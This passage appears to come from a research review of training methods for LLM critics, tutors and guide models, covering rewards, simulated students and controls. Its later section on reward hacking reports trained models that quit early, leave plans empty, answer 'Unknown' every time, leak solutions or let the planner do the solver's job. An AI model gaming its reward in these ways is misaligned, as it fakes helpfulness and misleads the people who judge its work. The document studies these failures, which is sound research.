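where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 for a right revision and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 for a right verdict. A penalty kept the critic close to its state after the first stage. The main text gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 and an appendix gives 0.9, so it's unclear how heavily the verdict counted. The table has their results on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B as both task model and critic.

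| Critic | Right after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 36.9% | – |
| SFT | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| RL on revisions, as in Xie and colleagues | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, run twice | 51.0% | 86.5% |

The first stage improved verdicts by 12 points over SFT but revisions by less than 2. The second stage alone did nearly as well as both stages in sequence, because its reward already includes the verdict. Rewarding both skills therefore seems to matter more than teaching them in order. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy also kept rising when the critic and task model repeated the exchange.

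Tang and colleagues combined the rewards differently. A critique gets a reward of 1 for approving a correct draft and 0 for any wrong verdict, even if a revision happens to be correct. For rejecting a wrong draft, it gets 1 plus $\lambda$ times the share of its eight revisions that are correct. With eight critiques per draft, a wrong draft can require 64 revisions, so they trained for 600 steps with $\lambda = 0$, which needs no revisions, and then for 300 more with $\lambda = 1$.

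They also continued the first kind of training for the same extra time, which separates the benefit of the revision reward from that of longer training. These are the accuracies after one revision with Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
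| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over the same amount of training on verdicts alone. Most of the overall gain came from training that didn't use revisions. The task model revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, so better verdicts help directly. The critiques also grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens during RL. With a stronger reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised the score on AIME 2025 by 1.2 points but slightly lowered scores on the other two benchmarks. Tang and colleagues tested only one round of revision.

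A verdict reward can still favour a critic with a fixed opinion. If 80% of drafts are wrong, rejecting them all is right 80% of the time. Tang and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong draft per problem, while Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, changed the score. Their critic reads the code of a web page and predicts which requirements it meets, and browser tests supply the true answers. With $a_{\text{pass}}$ and $a_{\text{fail}}$ as the critic's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, its verdict score is

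$$D = a_{\text{pass}} + a_{\text{fail}} - 1.$$

If a page has requirements of both kinds, approving everything and rejecting everything both score 0. After 15 updates on $D$ alone, the reward also includes the average improvement from draft to revision. The trained system scored 11.3 points higher than the base model on one benchmark and 15.4 higher on another. But the same model writes, criticises and revises the page, and training improves all three skills together, so these gains don't measure the critic alone.

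### Would the draft have improved anyway?

A capable task model may improve its draft simply because it gets a second attempt. RCO tests this by also having task models revise without a critique. Across all task models, the judge preferred these revisions to the drafts 72.6% of the time, compared with 78.8–84.3% for revisions guided by RCO's critics. The difference was smaller for the strongest task model, Llama-3-70B, at 87.5% without a critique and 89.1–93.6% with one from RCO's critics. Critiques from the five untrained critics lowered its rate to 71.4–82.9%.

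The other projects mostly compared their critics with different kinds of feedback.

| Project | Controls |
|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | First draft; critique by the untrained model; raw test results |
| Xi and colleagues | First draft; a model trained to criticise itself; RL on the task model alone |
| Tang and colleagues | First draft; critique by the untrained model |

Xie and colleagues' task model scored 8.97% on CodeContests when given raw test results and 11.76% with the trained critic, which is strong evidence that the critiques contain useful advice. Xi and colleagues' hardest control was SCoRe, a method that trains the task model to correct itself. On MATH, with a seven-billion-parameter model, SCoRe reached 56.52%, compared with 45.74% for a first draft and 58.40% with their critic. Self-correction achieved about 85% of the critic's gain, though it requires access to the task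 model's weights.

Improvement that happens under any critique largely cancels out during training, because adding the same amount to the utility of all four critiques leaves RCO's targets unchanged, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Such improvement is a bigger problem when researchers filter critiques for SFT by whether the revision is right, as Xi and colleagues did for their 6,000 starting examples. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to criticism, points out that this check counts a repaired draft and one that was already right as equal successes.

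Comparing critiques of the same draft can still reward a vague one if the task model finds the error itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique only if the revision is right and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. Kim and colleagues went further and had a judge read the draft, critique and revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the task model follows the critique and whether that aspect of the draft improves.

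They also ran the most complete set of controls. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts, which averaged 72.33 on a writing benchmark, with different feedback.

| Feedback | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Trained critic's critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the full gain came without any critique, and most of the rest depended on the critique fitting the draft. Kim and colleagues also trained a critic only on whether the revision was better. It gained 2.11, so it also learned to give useful advice from this simpler reward. Some of the remaining gap may come from the reward scales, because the simpler reward had three values and the full one had ten.

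## How is data made for tutors, whose student must be simulated?

A critic has done its job when the revision is right, but a tutor is meant to help the student solve similar problems alone later, so it may have failed even if the student's next answer is right. Tutoring data is also harder to produce because researchers can't test several hints on the same student the way they test several critiques on one draft. The student would still remember the earlier hints. Researchers therefore use a model to predict how the student would have replied to each message, and any errors in its predictions end up in the training data.

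*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs this way to train Llama-3.1-8B, which CodeSteer also trains. The dialogues come from MathDial, a collection in which crowd workers help GPT-3.5, which plays a student who has got a school mathematics problem wrong.

### Scoring a message by the predicted reply

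For each tutor turn, Scarlatos and colleagues collected four candidate messages:

- the message that the crowd worker wrote;
- one by GPT-4o, whose prompt included the scoring criteria;
- one by Llama-3.1-8B, told only to act as a mathematics tutor;
- one by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, with the same instruction.

GPT-4o mostly supplied good examples, and the smallest model mostly supplied bad ones. The crowd workers' messages often did better than their quality suggested, because short messages tended to get correct replies.

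Each candidate gets two scores. A student model called LLMKT reads the dialogue and the skills that the tutor's question requires, then estimates the probability $y$ that the student's next reply will be correct. GPT-4o checks six points of good teaching, such as whether the message identifies the error, offers a hint and withholds the final answer. It then gives an overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. The combined score is

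$$s = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, r,$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. Two candidates for the same turn form a pair if their scores differ by more than 0.1. This gave 9,662 training pairs from 483 dialogues, about half of all possible pairs. Both messages in a pair follow the same history, as DPO requires.

In one problem, Chloe buys chocolate-dipped strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars per half dozen. The student has to find her profit on 50 dozen, but has just counted the full 60 dollars from each dozen as profit. The table is based on the assumption that a mark of 1 becomes $r = 0$ and a mark of 10 becomes $r = 1$.

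| Next message | $y$ | Mark | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker: 60 dollars isn't the profit, because she had to buy the strawberries; try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o: half a dozen costs her 25 dollars, so she makes 5 on it; recalculate the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained tutor: first find the cost of half a dozen; what is 50 divided by 2? | 0.84 | 10 | 0.92 |

The first two messages' scores differ by 0.46, so they would form a pair that favours GPT-4o's message. The third message comes from the finished tutor, but it would beat GPT-4o's by 0.125, which is also enough for a pair. Both messages got full marks for teaching, so that difference comes entirely from the student model. GPT-4o's full mark is generous, since its message does half of the calculation for the student.

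### Learning from human tutors and from GPT-4o

Scarlatos and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's messages, then applied DPO. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy on the crowd workers' messages.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama, SFT on crowd workers | 0.47 | 4.73 |
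| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The copy that imitated the crowd workers scored lower than both the crowd workers and the untrained model. Many of the crowd workers' messages only ask the student to try again. The copy always outputs its most probable next token, so it probably repeats these common phrases and leaves out the more specific hints. GPT-4o found a useful hint in 49% of the crowd workers' messages but in only 21% of the copy's. The copy also made more factual errors.

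This is weak evidence against data from human tutors in general. The tutors were crowd workers playing a role, and GPT-4o judged them by criteria that had been in its own prompt. When two university students marked a sample of messages, GPT-4o led the crowd workers by only 0.7 points (8.07 against 7.36), compared with 2.4 points when GPT-4o was the judge. However, the researchers had removed low-quality crowd-worker messages before drawing that sample.

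On a subset of 500 turns, higher values of $\lambda$ generally raised the predicted chance of a correct reply and lowered the teaching mark, as expected. However, raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 did not further increase predicted correctness, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the teaching mark. A small weight on either score therefore seems to help with the other.

Researchers can also build pairs without a student model. For *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had GPT-5 write a good response to a student's mistake and GPT-4.1 make one aspect of it worse, for example by missing the mistake or revealing the answer. This gave 29,390 pairs in which the better response was largely known in advance. When GPT-4.1 was told to make a response less clear, it often produced an equally good paraphrase, so the researchers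 halved the weight of those pairs.

Human judges preferred the resulting eight-billion-parameter tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons. Automatic judges disagreed widely with each other. GPT-5 rated 76% of its own factually correct messages as giving the student something to do next, while a small model trained to evaluate tutors rated only 20% that way. As with critiques, grading a message by reading it is unreliable.

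### How far to trust the student model

The rise from 0.49 to 0.65 is a prediction by LLMKT, the same student model that helped choose the training pairs. LLMKT has an AUC of 0.76 on MathDial, so given one turn with a correct reply and one with a wrong reply, it assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. Scarlatos and colleagues take this as evidence that its estimates are reliable.

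However, the AUC compares predictions across different students and problems, whereas a preference pair compares two messages to the same student about the same problem. Suppose half of the turns involve strong students, who answer correctly 75% of the time, and half involve weak students, who do so 25% of the time. A model given only the type of student would reach an AUC of 0.75 while giving all four candidate messages the same score. LLMKT's predictions do change with the message, as the strawberry example shows, but its AUC doesn't establish that it scores the better message higher.

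The two university students also ranked messages by how likely they were to get a correct reply, at 50 points in ten dialogues. The trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the crowd workers. But the raters' rankings hardly agreed. Their Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. Ignoring ties, they put two messages in the same order about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. LLMKT's agreement with them was about as low, at 0.08. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that LLMKT often rated the candidates almost equally, which makes their order hard to guess.

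No real students took part, which the researchers call their most significant limitation. Even LLMKT was trained on data from GPT-3.5 playing a student, so it learned to predict GPT-3.5's mistakes.

### The cost of looking one turn ahead

A tutor can most reliably get a correct reply by asking an easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised its predicted success mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. It also more often asked questions where other tutors told the student what to do.

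Up to a point, this is good teaching. A student who has failed several times may need a smaller step, and many of the tutor's questions still required thought. In one dialogue, the tutor asked how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute, so the student had to work out what to do with the two numbers. The university students also gave the tutor the highest marks for teaching, 8.55 on average.

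But smaller steps don't necessarily get a student through the problem more reliably. If a solution takes three questions and the student answers each correctly 84% of the time, the chance of getting all three right is $0.84^3 \approx 0.59$, the same as the predicted chance for GPT-4o's single, harder question. The first small question would still score 25 percentage points higher on a measure that covers only the next turn.

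When the tutor splits up the problem, it also does the planning. Chloe's student already knew that a dozen costs 50 dollars and brings in 60, and only had to subtract. The question about half of 50 is easier to answer but doesn't address that step. The score doesn't reward the tutor for withdrawing its help later, or measure whether the student can solve the next problem without it.

CodeSteer avoids this short-sightedness by continuing each branch to the end of the exchange. Doing the same for a tutor would require a simulated student that keeps replying, learns from what the tutor writes and then takes a test alone. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish simulating performance (what a student can do now) from simulating learning (how the student changes). They argue that training an adaptive tutor requires simulating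 learning. LLMKT simulates only performance, because it predicts one reply.

### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Yuan and colleagues describe a "competence paradox" in which developers train a language model to solve problems correctly, then ask it to make a particular learner's mistakes. Because the model can't forget how to solve the problem, its mistakes may look like an expert's slips, whereas a real misconception recurs whenever the same kind of problem comes up.

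Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues later compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school pupils who had chatted with human tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform (*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, 2026). Each simulated student read the real dialogue up to a certain point and wrote the pupil's next message.

| Simulated student | Same kind of reply | Right or wrong, like the pupil | Same error as the pupil |
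|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that dialogue | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on real dialogues | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO | 68% | 58% | 5% |

Training on real dialogues helped the small model choose the right kind of reply, such as an answer, a question or an acknowledgement. GPT-4.1's small lead on correctness is misleading, because it mostly gave right answers, as did the pupils. It almost never reproduced a pupil's actual error, and even with a summary of the dialogue it did so less than a fifth of the time. A tutor trained with such a simulated pupil gets credit for correcting mistakes that real pupils wouldn't make.

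The simulators also differed from real pupils in style. Real pupils' replies averaged 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for the best-trained simulator and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 given an example dialogue. The trained simulators replied in much the same way whichever pupil they were simulating, whereas some real pupils write a lot and others consistently sound helpless.

Giving the simulator information about the individual student helps somewhat. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 670 students and trained one model to summarise a student's last eight answers and three dialogues, and another to reply as that student. For DPO, the preferred reply was the student's own, and the rejected reply was one the simulator wrote when given the profile of someone with a different command of the skill. The finished system's replies matched the real student's in being right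 or wrong 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% after SFT without the history and 46.6% for GPT-5.4 with it.

Simulated students do better in tests of whether people can spot them. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), experts saw replies from a real student and two simulators without knowing which was which. They selected the paper's own simulator 41.7% of the time and the real student 42.1%. But a reply can sound like a student's and still be wrong for the particular student being simulated. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of research up to August 2026, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) call surface plausibility the weakest form of validation. Tutor training depends on what they call interventional fidelity, meaning that the simulated student changes as a real one would after different tutor messages. Recorded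 dialogues can't test this directly, because each student received only one message at each point.

### Training a student that responds to advice

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train simulators that both resemble a particular learner and respond to guidance. Because individual learners leave few records, they first trained a four-billion-parameter model on the pooled records of many learners, then specialised copies for 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. Fidelity is how well a simulator matches the person's own moves, errors or answers, and responsiveness is how well it corrects a wrong answer after guidance.

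| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim / GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.515 / 0.232 | 0.907 / 0.719 |
| English writing | 0.562 / 0.514 | 0.642 / 0.595 |
| Mathematics | 0.638 / 0.612 | 0.918 / 0.710 |

The large gain in fidelity is limited to chess. The responsiveness scores have a more basic problem, because they compare the simulator's second answer with a fixed correct answer rather than with what the learner did next. In chess, the correct answer is a chess engine's recommended move, and a language model wrote the guidance. Real players often fail to find the best move after a hint, but a simulator that always found it would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because a simulator that ignores guidance can't help to train a tutor. However, a simulator that succeeds even after poor guidance is also of little use for training.

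They then used the pooled chess simulator to train a tutor with RL. The tutor explained a player's recorded mistake, the simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the move was. Competitive chess players rated the results.

| Tutor's training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
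| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to the simulator, but the StudentSim reward also penalised false descriptions of the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. These extra parts directly target what the first and third columns measure, where the gains are largest. The guidance rating is a fairer test of the simulator, and the lead over GPT-5.4 on that rating was 0.23 points. A run without the extra parts would show how much of that lead came from a better simulated student.

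### Rewarding the whole dialogue

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a tutor using a simulated student. The simulator records which parts of a problem the student has mastered and updates this record after each turn. A separate profile describes traits such as attention and perseverance. The simulator chooses what the student will do, such as try an answer or ask for help, before writing the reply. PEARL trains the tutor first on 193,000 examples generated with this simulator, then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores complete dialogues on eight aspects of teaching.

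These rewards made the dialogues much longer. RL raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but increased the length from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds, so the tutor went from one extreme to the other: a reward for the next reply favours small steps, and a reward for the whole dialogue, without a charge for length, favours many of them. Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the scores for each aspect into five bands and reduced each score slightly for extra rounds:

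$$\tilde r = \ell + (r - \ell)\,\gamma^{\,N - N_{\min}}.$$

Here $r$ is the middle of the band, $\ell$ is its lower edge, $N$ is the number of rounds and $N_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest completed dialogue for the same problem. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.98, ten extra rounds lower a score of 0.9 only to about 0.88, and extra rounds can never push it into the band below. The average dialogue length still fell from 15.0 to 6.9 rounds. One likely reason is that the method scales rewards within each group, as GRPO does. When all dialogues in a group fall into the same band, their rewards differ only because of length, and the scaling magnifies that difference.

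An outside judge scored the final tutor 84.2 and the untrained model 69.1. Teachers who compared dialogues without knowing their source also preferred the final tutor to the untrained model, by 66% to 34% with ties split evenly, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL. Most of the improvement seems to come from the rewards. Replacing an older simulator with PEARL's when generating the SFT examples raised the score by only 2.1 points.

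It is less clear whether PEARL's students are realistic. When experts saw a real Eedi reply next to a simulated one, they identified the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for two older simulators. With 1,000 dialogues sampled, the lead over the better of these could be due to chance. In another test, PEARL's students gave a wrong answer in only 4.5% of their turns and a partly correct one in 25.3%, so a tutor trained with them gets little practice with plain mistakes. The trained tutor still outperformed the untrained model with both older simulators, by 11.0 and 14.9 points, so it hadn't merely adapted to one simulated student. But all three simulators are language models playing a role, and they may share faults.

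### Evidence from real learners

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, compared simulated and real students. They trained a small model to choose one of 20 teaching prompts for a language-model tutor, depending on the subject and topic. With simulated students, conversations scored 0.694 for teaching quality under the trained chooser and 0.647 under the single prompt that the tutoring company already used. In a randomised trial with 359 Dutch high-school students, the chooser scored 0.565 and the company's prompt 0.569. The trial didn't test exactly the same model, because its chooser had much less practice with simulated students and continued to learn from real ones. But the company's prompt, which was the same in both settings, scored 0.078 lower with real students, a bigger difference than the chooser's 0.047 gain in simulation.

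In the trial, students went on to do exercises after 19.1% of conversations when the chooser used its preferred prompt, and after 19.6% with the company's prompt. The figure was 28.1% when the chooser varied its prompts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Few projects get as far as a trial with students. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned anything. One tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new material or still remembered it later. Some of these studies found that tutors help people learn, especially when the help has a clear teaching structure or adapts to the learner. In a five-month trial in high schools, students did better in an unaided final exam when reinforcement learning had chosen the difficulty of their exercises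 than when they followed a fixed sequence. But that system learned which exercise to set next, so its success doesn't show that preference pairs built from predicted replies teach a tutor what to write.

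## When does a guide learn to score well without helping?

A tutor can raise the predicted share of correct replies without teaching real students anything more. That would be reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define by comparing two rewards. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that behaviour $\pi$ earns, there must be two behaviours such that

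$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and always cleans the same rooms, no such reversal is possible. But a reversal becomes possible again if the robot can choose rooms at random. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom nine times in ten earns an average of 0.9 points, less than the 1 point for the attic alone, but gives the owner an average of 1.9 clean rooms instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a model can mix behaviours freely, a proxy is unhackable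 only if it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

Language models choose their outputs at random, so nearly every practical score is hackable in this sense. CodeSteer's tree score, for instance, ranks a guide that is right 80% of the time after two rounds above one that is right 90% of the time after four. But a hackable score doesn't have to make behaviour worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts training as reward hacking only when the trained model earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the 2022 one. By the 2024 definition, CodeSteer's DPO didn't hack its score, because it raised the plain success rate.

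### Giving up early

CodeSteer's score charges for every round even when the answer is wrong, so a quick failure scores higher than a slow one. Suppose that GPT-4o's first answer is wrong and the guide model decides in round 2 whether to accept it. Accepting it scores −2. Continuing to round 5 scores 10 if the final answer is correct and −5 if it is wrong. With a chance of success $p$, continuing is worth

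$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5.$$

Quitting scores higher when $15p - 5 < -2$, which means $p$ is below 0.2. A preference pair needs a score gap of more than 2, so a pair can favour quitting only when $p$ is below 1/15 (about 6.7%).

Chen and colleagues anticipated this and keep a pair only if at least one of its scores is positive.

| Chance of success by continuing | Score for continuing | Score for quitting | Pair without the rule | Pair with the rule |
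|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | −2 | Favours quitting | None |
| 5% | −4.25 | −2 | Favours quitting | None |
| 10% | −3.5 | −2 | None | None |
| 25% | −1.25 | −2 | None | None |
| 40% | 1 | −2 | Favours continuing | Favours continuing |

In this comparison the rule removes only the harmful pairs. Continuing scores more than 2 above −2, and therefore above zero, only when it succeeds more than a third of the time. But the guide model is still not trained to persist when its chance of success is between zero and a third, even though, when the current answer is wrong, persisting can only help.

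The rule does more harm when neither message ends the exchange. Suppose two openings lead to success 30% and 5% of the time, and all their branches run to round 5. They score −0.5 and −4.25. The first opening is clearly better, but the rule discards the pair because both scores are negative. If every branch of a question fails, all scores lie between −5 and −2 and the question contributes no pairs. This loses little, because the branches differ only in length and could only teach the guide to quit sooner. Still, the hardest questions, on which even good guidance usually fails, end up with the fewest pairs.

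Another solution would be to score every wrong ending −5, whatever the round. Quitting on a wrong answer could then never score higher than continuing, and the pair of openings above could stay. But the guide would have no reason to stop on hopeless questions, and failed exchanges already use most of CodeSteer's tokens. Chen and colleagues report no results for other ways of scoring failures or for training without their rule, so it is unknown how often their guide would have learned to quit without it.

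There is also evidence that a guide can learn to give no guidance. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to plan and another to solve mathematics problems from the plan. In one experiment, the planner had to choose between breaking the problem down, rewriting it and leaving the plan empty, and to write its choice in a strict data format. The reward depended on the solver's accuracy, with a penalty for format errors. When both models had one billion parameters, the planner soon left every plan empty, which is the easiest way to avoid format errors, so its reward came from the solver's unaided work. When both had eight billion, the planner learned to choose more elaborate plans for harder problems.

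Models that answer questions directly can also learn to stop attempting an answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model using GRPO, with a reward for correct outcomes, led it to answer "Unknown" every time on one of two deduction tasks.

### Giving away the solution

A guide can also score well by doing the task model's work, which defeats the purpose of tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 mathematics problems. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student model answers the problem several times, and $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct answers. The dialogue is still in the student model's input, so the student can copy any solution the tutor has revealed.

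To discourage this, a language model judges each complete dialogue. It checks for leaked answers and for helpfulness, twice each, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 only if all four verdicts are favourable. Otherwise it is 0. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda,$$

so any unfavourable verdict costs $\lambda$. Unlike the weighted average that Scarlatos and colleagues used for their preference pairs, this reward adds nothing for good teaching beyond avoiding the penalty. The training method was GRPO with eight dialogues per problem. On 500 test problems, a judge from another model family then checked for leaks.

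| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate, in points | Dialogues that leak the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| RL, $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| RL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| RL, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| RL, $\lambda = 1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| RL, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| RL, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| RL without $r_{\text{sol}}$ | 7.6 | 3.4% |
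| LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor leaked the solution in nine out of ten dialogues. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ removed most of the leaks and lowered the student's gain by only 5.3 points. Above 0.5 the results are irregular. $\lambda = 1.25$ did better than $\lambda = 1$ on both measures, so differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

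The tutor still leaked in 15.1% of dialogues at $\lambda = 1.25$, although with perfect judges any $\lambda$ above 1 should stop leaks altogether. A leak would then raise the reward only if it raised the solve rate by more than $\lambda$, and the solve rate can't rise by more than 1. One possible reason is that the judges miss some leaks. If they catch a share $d$, the expected penalty is only $d\lambda$, so with $d = 0.8$ a penalty of 1.25 is just enough to cancel the largest possible gain. The judge in the test may also use a stricter definition of a leak. Tutors with low penalties also used fragments of the answer, such as asking for 2 + 3, which leave the student almost nothing to work out.

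Too much weight on withholding answers leads to the opposite failure. Without $r_{\text{sol}}$ in the reward, the tutor rarely leaked, but its students gained less than those of the untrained model. LearnLM 2.0, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested but didn't train, leaked least, but its student model gained only 4.3 points. It also got the highest rating from a separate model that scores teaching quality, while the tutor with $\lambda = 0$ got the lowest. Choosing a tutor by student gains alone, or by teaching rating alone, would therefore have meant choosing a poor one.

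Using the judges to filter stored dialogues didn't reduce leaking. The untrained model leaked in 29.3% of dialogues, compared with 36.0% after SFT on only the dialogues the judges accepted and 35.6% after a multi-turn version of DPO on accepted and rejected dialogues. The penalty worked in RL, where it was applied to new dialogues from the tutor itself.

Even the best setting in the table measures whether the student model can answer a problem it has just discussed. Testing the model on a different problem, without the dialogue in its input, would make copying useless. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest testing later whether students can transfer what they learned, but they didn't run such a test, and no real students took part.

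In CodeSteer, the guide model could give GPT-4o the right answer without harm, since the user wants an answer, not a lesson. But a small guide model could also give GPT-4o a wrong answer to copy. This is a greater concern when the two models are equally capable and train together, because then nothing stops the guide from answering instead of guiding.

### When the planner takes over

In ReMA, the planner is the guide model and the solver is the task model, but training changes both. In the single-round version, they start as separate copies of the same model. In the multi-round version, they share one set of weights and receive different instructions. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the solver's answers. To keep the planner from solving the problem itself, Wan and colleagues subtract 1 from this reward if its message contains an answer in the box that normally marks a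 final result.

They also tried rewarding the planner for consistent answers from the solver:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of times the most common answer occurs}}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

This reward doesn't depend on correctness. If the planner writes down an answer and the solver copies it every time, $R$ is 1 even if the answer is wrong. The planner did start to include final answers in its messages despite the penalty for boxed answers, perhaps by leaving out the box. The solver became a checker. A sentence saying that it would check the solution appeared 30 times as often as under the ordinary reward. This isn't necessarily harmful, but it shows how easily a reward changes which model does which job.

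A reward for correct answers doesn't guarantee a sensible division of labour either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's solver often sends back an empty message or a copy of what the planner wrote. In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed that L occurs twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver replied with a blank, then returned 2,520 when the planner declared the problem finished. The correct answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260.

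To measure each model's influence, Zhang and colleagues block attention from later text to one message, so the model continues as if it couldn't read that message. They compare its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions hardly change, the message had little influence. In untrained models, both the planner and the solver had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Instructing the solver never to give trivial replies narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

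Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's training objective, which divides each exchange's contribution by its number of rounds $T$. The aim is to keep long exchanges from dominating. If $Z_t$ is the update that round $t$ would produce without this division, the actual update is $Z_t/T$. For a short exchange $S$ and a long one $L$ that start the same way and earn the same reward, the sizes of the updates have the ratio

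$$\frac{\lVert Z_t^{S}\rVert / T_S}{\lVert Z_t^{L}\rVert / T_L} = \frac{T_L}{T_S}\cdot\frac{\lVert Z_t^{S}\rVert}{\lVert Z_t^{L}\rVert}.$$

If two correct exchanges produce equally large updates before division by the number of rounds, an exchange of two rounds reinforces each of its messages twice as strongly as an exchange of four. In the first 20 training steps, exchanges with empty or copied replies had fewer rounds, so the correct ones among them would get stronger reinforcement per message.

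This explanation is incomplete. For wrong answers, the same formula penalises the shorter exchange more, not less as Zhang and colleagues write. GRPO also measures each reward against the group's average, so if short and long exchanges were right equally often, the pushes towards and away from short ones would cancel on average. Dividing by $T$ therefore favours short exchanges only where they already succeed more often than long ones. A simpler reason for the solver to become idle is that both roles share the same weights, so the planner can solve a problem about as well as the solver can.

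Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to the training:

- It no longer divides by the number of rounds.
- It adds a small reward for messages that influence the next one, averaged over messages with nearly the same meaning so that wording matters less.
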